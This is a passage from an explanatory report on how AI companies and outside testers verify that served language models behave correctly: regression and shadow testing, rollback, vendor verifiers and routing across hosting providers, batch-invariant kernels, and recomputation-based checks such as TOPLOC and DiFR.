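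After a canary release ends, the regression suite has to catch any faults that got through. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite, a small set of tests covering the most important tasks and earlier failures. It would run automatically after a change to the model, the prompt templates, the way the system ranks documents, or much of the document collection. The tests check for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive information and increased bias, while allowing the wording to vary. A company that serves models would also run the suite after changes to the compiler, kernels, numerical precision or routing.

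The suite should also run on a schedule, because a service can get worse without a deployment. Hardware ages, customers start sending longer conversations, and a business partner may change something on its side. GitHub runs its tests against its production models every day.

### Copied traffic and users' privacy

Test prompts written by engineers will never cover everything that customers do. A shadow evaluation can fill some of the gaps by using copies of real requests, a technique Google calls traffic teeing.

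Testing is difficult because two healthy copies of a model may also give different answers. X's *Diffy* describes a tool, built when the company was called Twitter, that sends every request to one copy of the new code and two copies of the old code. Differences between the two old copies' answers show how much answers vary naturally. A Netflix engineer presented a similar system at QCon SF, a software conference, in 2022. It replays pairs of identical requests against two versions of a service and filters out effectively all the noise. This filtering is much harder with language models, which often word the same answer differently, so a company has to compare what the answers do.

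Suppose the company copies 1,000 booking requests in this way. The new path chooses a different flight search from the old one in 90 cases, but the two old copies differ from each other in 70, so the new path adds about 20 differences, or 2% of requests. To find out whether the new searches are worse, the company grades each pair of answers. If 45 requests succeed only on the old path and 25 only on the new one, the net loss is 20 successes per 1,000 requests. Requests on which both paths succeed or both fail don't affect the net loss, so a batch of unusually hard requests doesn't count against the new path.

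Shadow requests must not have real effects. Google warns that artificial traffic to a billing system could charge people's credit cards, and a copied booking request could buy a second ticket, so the shadow path needs dummy tools. A shared cache can also distort speed comparisons, because one system may run faster on text that the other has already processed.

Privacy is a more serious objection. Customers send AI models medical questions, unpublished code and business documents. Copying this material to another group of servers creates another place it could leak from, and an engineer investigating a difference will want to read it. Anthropic limits engineers' access to it, which slowed the company's investigation in 2025.

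Supporters can reply that most of the design needs no customer data. The company writes the canary prompts and regression tests itself. For shadow evaluations, it can use synthetic requests modelled on common tasks, or real ones from people who have agreed, including conversations that users submit as feedback. It can also use requests from its own staff. GitHub switches some of its employees to a new model before release, and OpenAI moved all its staff to the public Codex setup during its investigation.

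These substitutes have gaps. Google finds that artificial traffic exercises most of a system's code but few of the states the system can be in, especially when caches and sticky routing are involved. Feedback mostly contains failures, and a software company's staff are not typical customers. A company could let software compare copied requests, keep only the scores and path labels, and delete the text. Its engineers would then know that a path had become worse but would have to recreate the problem with their own prompts. This would work well for faults that affect many ordinary requests, but less well for a fault that appears only in long, unusual conversations, because the engineers may not know what to recreate.

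### The load on live servers

Tests on live servers use chips that could otherwise serve customers. In its job advert for deployment engineers, Anthropic says that validation and new deployments compete with live requests for the same hardware. In another undated advert, *Staff + Sr. Software Engineer, Cloud Inference Launch Engineering*, the company calls computing power "our scarcest resource" and asks for validation that uses little enough of it to run on the chips that serve customers.

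Spreading small tests over the whole day would be better than testing only at night, when some faults would stay hidden. Google notes that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, and Anthropic's top-k fault depended on batch size. A log-probability check needs only one token, so it can run often. The company can run the full regression suite only at deployments and once a day, and test busy paths more often than quiet ones.

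### From alarm to rollback

A single bad result should not trigger an alert to an engineer. Google typically requires a condition to last for at least two rounds of checks before its monitoring system sends an alert. In one of its examples, the system sends an alert when errors have exceeded both 1% of responses and one per second for two minutes.

An alarm for answer quality could follow the same pattern. It might go off when one path scores below the reference in two consecutive runs while the others stay level. If scores fall on every path at once, engineers should suspect something the paths share, such as the system prompt or perhaps the marking model.

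The company can then set the router to send traffic away from the bad path. It can do this before it knows the cause, which is especially useful when a fault is as hard to diagnose as Anthropic's top-k bug. But the healthy paths must have enough spare capacity. If the bad path carries half the traffic, diverting it may overload the rest.

Rollback means returning the path to the last configuration that passed the tests, and it can go wrong. In one OpenAI outage, engineers restored service by about 2:50 a.m. by rolling back an incompatible configuration, but an automatic process then deployed it again. The engineers had to repeat the rollback and block further deployment, and service fully recovered at about 4:58 a.m. OpenAI later fixed a bug in its blocking mechanism. A rollback system therefore also needs a reliable way to block redeployment of the configuration it removed.

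The company should send both kinds of probe through the repaired path again before customers return to it. It should then add the request that exposed the fault to its regression suite.

### When a cloud partner sells the model

The serving company has fewer advantages when another business controls part of the path. Anthropic may be unable to send a request to a particular server behind Amazon's Bedrock, divert Bedrock's traffic or decide when a fix arrives there. Its 2025 routing fix had reached Anthropic's own platforms while it was still being rolled out to Bedrock.

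It is not entirely clear how much control Anthropic has. In its customer guidance, Anthropic describes Amazon as the operator of the Bedrock stack, but in its job advert for cloud engineers, it says that one of its own teams owns Claude "end-to-end" on each cloud platform, including routing, inference and day-to-day operations. The engineers also investigate why inference behaves differently on Anthropic's own service and on its partners' clouds. Anthropic lists "config drift", the gradual divergence of settings that should match, among the causes.

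The developer can still do some testing by buying access through each partner and sending routed probes as an ordinary customer. The partner can run the developer's prompt set behind its own load balancer and share the scores for each path. A contract could also state who must divert traffic when a test fails. With an open-weight model there may be no contract, and then only the hosting provider can test every path.

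### What companies have reported

No company appears to have reported a fault that continuous testing of every live path caught before customers complained. The nearest example is from OpenAI, which discovered its weaker older machines by testing each type of hardware separately, as supporters of pinned tests would predict. But OpenAI ran these extra tests because users were already complaining. Tibo said the company would keep a permanent team on the real-world performance of Codex.

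The same investigation also suggests that testing on production infrastructure can miss faults. OpenAI ran evaluations on its production infrastructure for every command-line version of Codex from 0.40 to the latest, and found equal performance on a number of them. Those versions should have included the release of 1 October, which contained the fault that an outside developer reported the following January. If so, OpenAI tested the faulty release without detecting the fault.

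GitHub's daily tests began before Anthropic made its promise. GitHub says that when scores fall, it investigates and sometimes changes its prompts to restore quality. This suggests that the tests have found real declines, though GitHub names none. GitHub is largely a customer of the companies whose models it tests, so it can detect a decline but cannot repair the serving stack.

Anthropic has not published results from the evaluations it promised in September 2025. In April 2026, the company said it had immediately confirmed that the Claude Code problems did not affect its API and inference layer. Continuous tests would allow such a quick answer, but the company did not explain how it knew. The two job adverts show that it wanted engineers to build or extend much of this system, including shadow traffic, correctness checks and automatic deployment, but not how much of it already worked.

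A company has little reason to announce a fault that it fixed before anyone noticed, so the lack of reported successes is weak evidence that the tests fail. The known failures are more informative. In spring 2026, Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems in Claude Code, and the company said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had made the fixes possible. It had also said after the 2025 faults that evaluations and monitoring were not enough and that it needed continuous reports from users.

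## The case for outside checks on hosting providers

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how other companies run them. Moonshot AI can't direct a test to a specific server pool at another company or roll back that company's software, but a customer who gets a broken tool call from a badly served copy of Kimi K2 may well blame the model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which announced tests for hosting providers (hosts, for short), warned that trust in open models will collapse if users can't tell a weak model from a badly served one.

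Supporters of outside checks want developers, routers and independent testers to run the same tests on every host and publish the results. Customers can easily compare prices and speeds, but comparing accuracy takes work, so a host that sacrifices accuracy to be cheaper or faster may win business from one that doesn't. A public ranking gives less accurate hosts a commercial reason to improve, and one round of testing can serve thousands of customers.

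There is good evidence that the same model performs differently on different hosts. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes tests of several open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI found differences between hosts for every model, and larger problems with a newer model, GLM-4.6, than with established ones such as Qwen3. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and others enforced lower output limits than they advertised. Epoch AI counted a request that still failed after three retries as a wrong answer, so some of the gaps reflect overloaded services. OpenRouter, which has an interest in the subject, covered the cost of using its platform, but Epoch AI kept control of what it published.

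### Comparing tool calls with the official service

Moonshot AI released its first test, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, in 2025. It sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. It produces two scores. Trigger similarity measures whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same prompts as the official service. Schema accuracy is the share of the copy's tool calls that have the right fields and data types.

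Suppose the official service calls a tool on 500 prompts and a host does so on 450, with 420 prompts in common. The host has made 30 calls that the official service did not make and missed 80 that it did. Trigger similarity combines two fractions in a measure called F1:

precision = 420/450 = 0.93

recall = 420/500 = 0.84

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.88

An F1 of 0.88 would be excellent, because even Moonshot's service doesn't reproduce its own decisions exactly. When the company tested it repeatedly, the average score was 76% for Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, and 84% for K2 0905. Moonshot therefore set the pass marks at 73% and 80%.

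Low F1 scores can also be misleading. The official K2 Thinking service called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 prompts, so a host that called one on every prompt, without deciding whether it was needed, would have perfect recall and an F1 of 2 × 1,958/(4,000 + 1,958), or 66%.

These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

| Model | Host | Trigger similarity | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
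| K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,958 | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Fireworks | Passed | 1,703 | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Google Vertex | Passed | 1,945 | 85.76% |
| K2 Thinking | Novita | 72.22% | 1,778 | 96.46% |
| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 68.10% | 3,657 | 83.05% |
| K2 0905 | Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| K2 0905 | DeepInfra | Passed | 1,365 | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Together | Passed | 1,266 | 71.96% |
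| K2 0905 | Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 84.47% |

The published counts imply that Chutes called tools on nearly all the prompts where the official service did, plus about 1,700 others, while Nebius did so on fewer than 40% of them. Groq's calls were always well formed but often came on different prompts from the official service's. Together's calls mostly came on the same prompts but were sometimes malformed.

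Baseten, Together, AtlasCloud and Volc all had a schema accuracy of 72% or 73% on K2 0905. Moonshot also tested the open-source serving programs SGLang and vLLM, which scored 73% and 76%. These similar scores suggest that the hosts shared a software problem.

### How the test led to repairs in vLLM

An engineer began investigating Kimi K2's lost tool calls on vLLM by running this test, and traced the losses to three faults. The vLLM project describes the repairs.

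The missing marker at the start of the model's turn was the most damaging. For security, vLLM passed a chat template only the options that the template's code explicitly named. Kimi's code accepted the option for this marker through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM silently dropped the option. Moonshot changed its files to name the option, and the engineer proposed that vLLM let standard options through.

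The second fault affected conversations in which an earlier message contained a tool call but no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list. The template was written for plain text, so it printed the list's code into the prompt, which disrupted the model's responses. Moonshot rewrote the template to handle both text and lists.

The third was the overly strict parser. Moonshot recommended that hosts copy the clean-up step used in its own service, and the engineer proposed a more tolerant parser.

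After the repairs, trigger similarity was 83.57%, almost the same as the average when the official service was compared with itself. But 318 of the 1,325 tool calls were still invalid. The model sometimes called a tool that the customer had not offered, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model's output to tokens that fit the tools in the current request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time, which may also explain why the four hosts had similar scores.

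This is a good result for an outside check, because Moonshot put two of the repairs into the files that every host downloads, where they could help companies that had never run the test. The hosts are also harder to blame, since Moonshot's own template had contributed to the failures and its downloadable files did not include the Enforcer. OpenRouter has likewise found that tool-call parsers explain differences between hosts more often than quantisation does.

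### Six checks for later Kimi models

Testing tool calls reveals little about how well a host handles images or very long answers. After Moonshot released K2 Thinking, users reported strange benchmark scores. The company traced many of them to incorrect sampling settings, so it fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 in its own service's thinking mode. Other differences remained, and further tests showed they were widespread among hosts.

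In 2026, Moonshot released the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside its K2.6 model. It has six checks:

| Check | Task | Fault that it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Accept the required settings and reject others | Incorrect sampling settings |
| OCRBench | Read text in images, in about five minutes | A broken image pipeline |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about many kinds of images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
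| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems at length | Cache bugs and quantisation losses that short tests miss |
| K2VV ToolCall | Call tools when the official service does, in the right form | Wrong decisions about tools and malformed calls |
| SWE-bench | Repair real software | Failures over a complete coding task |

The cache in the fourth row stores the model's intermediate results for the text so far. A small error there may do little harm in a short answer but more in a long one.

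Pre-verification takes very little compute. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes a version for its testing toolkit that sends 11 requests in each configuration, each asking the model to say "OK". One request leaves the settings blank, five state the required values and five contain wrong ones. The host passes if it rejects the wrong values and accepts the rest. A host that accepts wrong values is letting customers choose settings that Moonshot considers harmful, though it isn't necessarily running the model badly.

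The full set takes much longer. Moonshot AI needed about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 chips each, running the checks one after another. That is up to 240 chip-hours. A host could reasonably do this before launching a model, but not every time it adjusts a server. Outsiders can't run the whole set because Moonshot has not released the SWE-bench check, which depends on a separate testing environment.

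Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their stacks before customers use them. It works with the developers of vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers to fix problems in that shared software. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard of hosts, but its announcement gave scores only for its own service. Hosts can use those scores, which include 98.4% on AIME 2025, as targets.

At least one other developer has adopted the idea. EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier* describes similar checks for hosts of MiniMax's M2, M2.5 and M2.7 models. One check detects replies that contain the model's reasoning but no answer, which EvalScope considers the most common deployment fault.

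### What happened after the gpt-oss scores were public

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. Within days, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had tested it 32 times at each of 11 hosts on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports median scores from 36.7% to 93.3%. The competition has 30 questions, so the best hosts typically got 28 right and the worst got 11.

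CompactifAI, which sells deliberately compressed models, scored lowest. Microsoft's Azure scored 80%. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so every request ran at medium effort even when the customer had asked for high. Microsoft fixed the fault on all its servers for the model.

By 20 August, Azure had risen from 80% to 93.3% and Groq from 86.7% to 93.3%. Amazon had fallen from 83.3% to 80%, a difference of one question, and Google's Vertex AI had joined the list at 83.3%. Clark reported that the spread had narrowed considerably by September.

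Publication probably helped, but hosts also improve as they learn to run a new model. Clark had seen the same pattern with DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K2. The Azure case is the clearest evidence for public comparison, because Microsoft confirmed the fault and the repair.

OpenAI also published a test that hosts could run themselves. *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025) describes a script that sends requests involving tools and checks whether the model picks the right tool and whether the reply has the right structure. A host should have no invalid requests and score above 90% on both the share of tasks where at least one of several attempts succeeds and the share where all attempts succeed. Kundel calls this largely a smoke test (a quick check for major faults) and recommends also running mathematics, science and health benchmarks.

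A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that compares hosts with its own reference implementation. The company runs the official weights at the developer's recommended precision and publishes the commands it used, so a host that disputes its score can try to reproduce the reference. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the index covers three areas:

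| Area | Questions or tasks | Runs of each | Typical reasons for a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 500 | 3 | Parsing errors, limits on tools |
| Hard academic questions | 250 | 10 | Truncated answers, reduced reasoning effort, quantisation |
| Recall from long documents | 25 | 25 | Small context windows, empty replies |

This produces 4,625 answers from each endpoint. Artificial Analysis expresses the score in each area as a percentage of the reference score and averages the three percentages. It also calculates a 95% confidence interval, so readers can see whether a gap might be noise.

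In the first results, some endpoints for gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calls, compared with 37% for the reference, or 59% of the reference score. If such an endpoint matched the reference in the other two areas, its overall score would be (59 + 100 + 100)/3, or 86%. A customer whose product depends on tools should therefore look at the separate scores. For GLM-5.2, tight output limits lowered scores the most, and the most restrictive endpoints scored half the reference or less on the academic questions. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

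In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts, ten of which scored at least 97% of the reference score. Novita, Cerebras and Groq scored between 90% and 93%, Together AI 81% and Google Vertex 78%. Amazon had the highest score, at 104%, after being near the bottom in August 2025.

The two rankings use different tests, so they don't show which hosts improved. For example, Together had one of the best mathematics scores in 2025 but may already have had trouble with tools. Google Vertex did poorly in both rankings, though, which suggests that a low public score is not always enough to make a host catch up.

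### Moving customers to better hosts

A ranking helps only the customers who read it, whereas a router can act on the results for everyone. OpenRouter has done this in two stages.

Since August 2025, OpenRouter has checked whether each tool call passing through its service is valid JSON (a standard format for structured data), names a tool that the customer offered, and has contents that match that tool's schema. In October 2025, Clark introduced Exacto, a set of endpoints that used only selected hosts. To qualify, a host needed high tool-call accuracy, a normal rate of tool use, and few customers who had blocked it. OpenRouter reported that Exacto scored 10–20% higher than its usual routing on two tool-use benchmarks.

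Exacto's weaknesses were that customers had to add a suffix to the model's name to use it and that staff updated the lists by hand. On 12 March 2026, OpenRouter replaced this arrangement with Auto Exacto, which by default reorders the hosts for any request that includes tools. It ranks them using speed, the error rate of real customers' tool calls, and scores on benchmarks that OpenRouter runs itself. It recalculates the order about every five minutes, putting hosts with abnormal results last and hosts with too little data in the middle.

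The two benchmarks are GPQA Diamond and a simulation of an airline's customer service, in which the model has to use tools to change bookings. OpenRouter pins each run to one endpoint so that another host can't answer in its place. For each model and benchmark, it takes the median score of all endpoints during roughly the first 21 days of testing. An endpoint moves down if its score falls more than two standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores usually vary) below that median.

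OpenRouter can take longer than one five-minute cycle to detect a decline, because it bases the benchmark score on the previous 32 days. Suppose the median is 70 and the threshold is 62, and a host that normally scores 70 drops to 50 overnight. If OpenRouter tested the host once a day and gave every day equal weight, the host's average would take 13 days to fall below 62. The error rate for real tool calls could rise much sooner, but only if the fault produced malformed calls.

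The threshold may also be too lenient. OpenRouter points out that hosts differ most when a model is new, but the median comes from those first weeks. If many hosts share a fault such as vLLM's missing marker, the median will be low. Moonshot and Artificial Analysis avoid this problem by comparing each host with a reference implementation.

OpenRouter reported that tool-call errors under its new routing fell by 88% for GLM-5 and by 80% for GLM-4.7, from roughly 8% of requests to closer to 1%. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate fell from 5.6% to 3.5%. DeepSeek V3.2 had only 16% fewer errors, but its score on the airline benchmark rose from 69% to 74%. These figures compare the old routing with less than two days of the new, so some of the change could reflect different customers or requests. The drop for the GLM models is large enough that better routing probably explains most of it.

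Customers may pay more under Auto Exacto, because OpenRouter's previous routing strongly favoured cheap hosts. They can return to the previous routing by asking OpenRouter to sort by price.

### Daily tests of closed models

Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model such as Claude, so they can't build a reference implementation. Independent trackers instead compare a service's current results with its past ones. AI Stupid Level's *Kimi K3 Benchmark & Live Performance Score* (2026) describes a site that applies this method to both open and closed models. Every day the site runs four long working sessions and nine tasks that require tools, to check whether the service has changed under the same model name.

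Another tracker gave Claude Code 50 software repair tasks a day. Its maker conceded on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that the daily results were too uncertain to be very useful and that weekly figures were more sensitive. If Claude normally solved 60% of the tasks, chance alone could produce a daily score from about 46% to 74%. The maker wanted a larger sample but estimated that even 50 tasks a day would cost $100–150 at API prices.

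In January 2026, a member of the Claude Code team said on Hacker News, in reply to complaints, that Anthropic had introduced a fault on 26 January and rolled it back two days later, as soon as it found the problem. The tracker may have helped draw attention to the decline, but the team member did not say in that reply how Anthropic found the fault.

### Whether the rankings can be trusted

Moonshot has a conflict of interest because it competes with the hosts it tests. Its newsletter announcing new results, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (Moonshot AI, 2025), also promoted its paid service as better at calling tools. Trigger similarity is scored against that service, so a host that made better decisions about when to use a tool would lose points for disagreeing with it.

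Schema accuracy is harder to rig, since anyone can check whether a tool call has the right form. Five rival hosts scored 100% on this measure for K2 0905, so Moonshot was willing to publish good results for its competitors. Hosts can also rerun the public half of the test. An independent reference such as Artificial Analysis's removes the direct conflict of interest, though someone must still choose the benchmarks and settings.

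OpenRouter doesn't compete with the hosts in the same way, but it depends on them as suppliers. At first, it shared poor results with them privately and gave them time to respond before it published full data. Clark believed that none of them had ever lowered quality on purpose. Private warnings are fairer to a host that has made an honest mistake, but the host's customers keep using the faulty service in the meantime. OpenRouter now publishes error rates and benchmark scores for individual hosts on its model pages.

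A router can also cause faults that appear to be the host's. When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, the requested reasoning effort didn't reach Amazon correctly, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Moonshot also tested many hosts through OpenRouter. Three of them had perfect schema accuracy on K2 0905, so the router wasn't corrupting every tool call. Still, a fair test of a host with a low score would include direct requests.

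Hosts may also tune their systems to the tests. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* includes 2,000 of Moonshot's prompts together with the official service's decisions. A host could recognise these prompts and send them to its best servers. Moonshot keeps the other 2,000 private, but a host receives them whenever Moonshot tests it and could save copies. Fresh prompts and unannounced tests from ordinary accounts would help. Researchers have also developed statistical tests to detect dishonest hosts. Some tuning is harmless, such as repairing a parser to pass the test, which also benefits the host's customers.

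A more basic limitation is that a few benchmarks cover only a small part of what people do with a model. Neither Moonshot's checks nor Auto Exacto's benchmarks would necessarily detect a host that had become worse at summarising medical records in Portuguese. OpenRouter's checks on real traffic cover many more uses, but they test only the form of the tool call. If the booking assistant searched for flights on the wrong day, the call would still pass as long as the date was in the right format.

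A host's score also averages over all the server pools behind its endpoint. If a routing error like Anthropic's sent 0.8% of a host's requests to the wrong pool, about 37 of the 4,625 answers in Artificial Analysis's index would come from that pool. Even if the error turned all 37 from right to wrong, the host could still appear to match the reference.

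## The case for proving that paths are equivalent

A benchmark can miss 37 bad answers among 4,625 because it measures averages, and healthy copies of a model also vary. Instead of sampling more, some engineers therefore want to make every path compute the same thing, or keep evidence of what each path computed, so that a single mismatch would reveal a fault.

Equivalence would also reduce testing. Many of the 360 combinations at the hypothetical company described earlier differ only in region or sales channel. If all servers with the same model, chip type and context pool gave identical answers, the company could run its full regression suite on 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 configurations. On the other 336 paths, it would only have to check that a few answers matched exactly.

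### Why identical weights give different answers

Chips round their results as they add, so the order of addition matters. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three numbers in a 16-bit format:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

The exact sum in the second pair of brackets is −65,503. Numbers of this size are 32 apart in the format, so the chip rounds the sum to −65,504 and the 1 disappears. A large model performs billions of additions for every token.

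The order of addition depends partly on the chip. In NVIDIA's Ampere generation, the circuits that multiply matrices add eight products at a time. Badash and colleagues found that the newer Hopper generation adds 16 at once and keeps one more bit while doing so. Software can't change the order within a single instruction, because that order is built into the silicon.

Batch size can also affect the output. When a server has many requests, each of a GPU's cores can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. When it has few, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and combines the partial results. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

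Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) showed that the unpredictable order in which parallel cores finish their work is usually not why a model gives different answers to the same request, as many engineers had thought it was. The company, which develops AI models, ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. A server given the same set of requests will normally repeat its answers, but customers can't control what others send, so the same request can get different answers.

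These differences can affect quality as well as wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can significantly change a model's responses. In reasoning models, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought and final answer.

### Making answers independent of the batch

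Thinking Machines Lab's remedy, called batch invariance, is to add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Software adding 1,000 numbers might normally divide them into four groups of 250 to use four cores, and into different groups when the server is busier. A batch-invariant kernel always uses groups of 256, with the last 232 numbers in a smaller group, so the partial sums never change.

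To test the method, the company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. With ordinary kernels, it got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

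The method made the model slower. In a separate test, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with vLLM's normal settings and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than normal. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% with SGLang.

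Critics thought this would slow a commercial service too much. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a batch-invariant kernel for matrix multiplication ran 63% slower than NVIDIA's own. One customer's request for a repeatable answer could also slow everyone else in the batch, cutting the server's output by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) instead proposes padding batches to a fixed shape, because most fast kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape.

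The slowdown from batch invariance has since shrunk considerably. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because software chooses between kernels according to the batch. They fixed the few values on which that choice depends. Tuned for each level of load, their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. With a slowdown of only 4–17%, a company could reasonably leave batch invariance on for all its customers. DeepSeek has already built batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models and reports very little overhead.

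Both vLLM and SGLang now offer batch invariance as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature for recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips. The validated models include DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. vLLM needs a separate library of operations on Huawei's Ascend chips. SGLang supports chips from all four companies. Its deterministic mode also works above temperature 0, where the same prompt and seed (the number that starts the random number generator) always give the same answer.

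Engineers still have to test that the guarantee holds. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by monishver11, describes a vLLM test that generates an answer in two ways and requires the text to be identical. Even with batch invariance switched on, the test sometimes failed on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs, though it passed on other hardware.

For a serving company, the main benefit is that canary prompts no longer need a range of acceptable answers. The company can send the same prompt and seed to 500 servers of one type, and any server that returns a different token is faulty. Batch invariance would also make some faults much easier to diagnose. Anthropic's top-k bug appeared and disappeared with the number of requests on the server. If the sampling code had behaved identically at every batch size, an engineer who saw the bug once could have reproduced it at will.

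But 500 servers can also return the same wrong answer. To find a fault they all share, the company has to compare their answers with something else.

### Recomputing an answer

A checker with the weights can rerun the model on a customer's prompt and the answer the model produced. This is faster than producing the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. The checker must then decide how much difference between the two runs to allow for rounding.

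*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. After every 32 tokens, the host records the 128 largest activations from the last layer and compresses them into 258 bytes. Rounding disturbs large numbers less than small ones. In tests with a small Llama model, the exponent, the part of a number that sets its rough size, matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations but 91.5% of all 4,096.

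The checker recomputes the activations and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects the answer if the remaining digits differ too much on average. The tests left a wide gap on either side of this limit:

| Difference between host and checker | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Software for the attention step | At most 28 |
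| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues found no false alarms and no missed changes in these tests. They expect small changes, such as light fine-tuning, to be harder to detect, and they found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation.

TOPLOC also can't check sampling. It shows that the model's activations fit the text, but a host could generate the text with a cheap model and then run the expensive one over it once to get the right activations. Similarly, if an honest company's sampling code drops the most likely token, as Anthropic's did in 2025, the activations will still be correct for whatever token comes out.

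*DiFR* fills this gap by checking the choice of token. Above temperature 0, serving software commonly adds random noise to each token's raw score and picks the highest total. Given the host's seed, the checker can generate the same noise and calculate

δ = highest total − total for the token that the host returned

If the checker would have picked the same token as the host, δ is 0. Suppose the checker computes a total of 14.20 for "Oslo" and 14.19 for "Bergen", and the host returned "Bergen". Then δ is 0.01, which is probably rounding. If the host's software had wrongly discarded both tokens and returned one with a total of 9, δ would be 5.2.

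One such token is weak evidence, so the checker averages δ over many tokens and sets the threshold using answers from trusted machines. The host and checker usually agree on more than 98% of tokens. With false alarms limited to 1%, the method could almost perfectly identify a model quantised to 4 bits from 300 tokens, roughly a long paragraph. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the model's cache was stored in 8 bits.

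The researchers, one of whom worked at Anthropic, also simulated a sampling bug. For 1% of tokens, the software ignored the model's scores and chose at random from the top two or the top 32 candidates. The checker easily detected both versions in a small Llama model. Detection was harder in a Qwen model when the trusted answers came from two GPU types, because legitimate differences between the GPUs widened the range that the checker had to accept. The average then failed to reveal the two-token bug or an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Giving more weight to rare, large values of δ restored detection.

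One of the honest setups, the Hugging Face library running the Qwen model, produced results that differed from vLLM's by about as much as the compressed cache's did. The researchers left this setup out of the main comparison and concluded that users must decide which differences they will accept. So a tolerance is partly a judgement about quality, even when the checker expresses it as a number.

### Removing the tolerance

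Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that recomputation needs no tolerance if the host keeps better records. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a way for rival countries to verify each other's use of AI chips. The host would record five things:

- the exact type of chip
- the weights, in the quantised form that it actually used
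- how it split the model across chips
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size each time the model ran

With these conditions fixed, unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions were certain kernels for integer-quantised models, which add numbers in an unpredictable order. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the models affected.

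The checker doesn't need the same chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four NVIDIA GPUs. In a test on one part of a small Qwen model, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers. The program doesn't yet cover chips from other companies or mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest models. It is also slow. A similar program by Badash and colleagues took 41 to 53 seconds to do a single large matrix multiplication on an Apple processor.

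A slow check is affordable if it covers only a small random sample. If a fraction p of the answers don't match their records and the checker examines k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a router sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong pool, and the two pools compute slightly different numbers. The checker would need only 373 answers to have a 95% chance of finding a mismatch, while a benchmark with thousands of questions could miss the fault.

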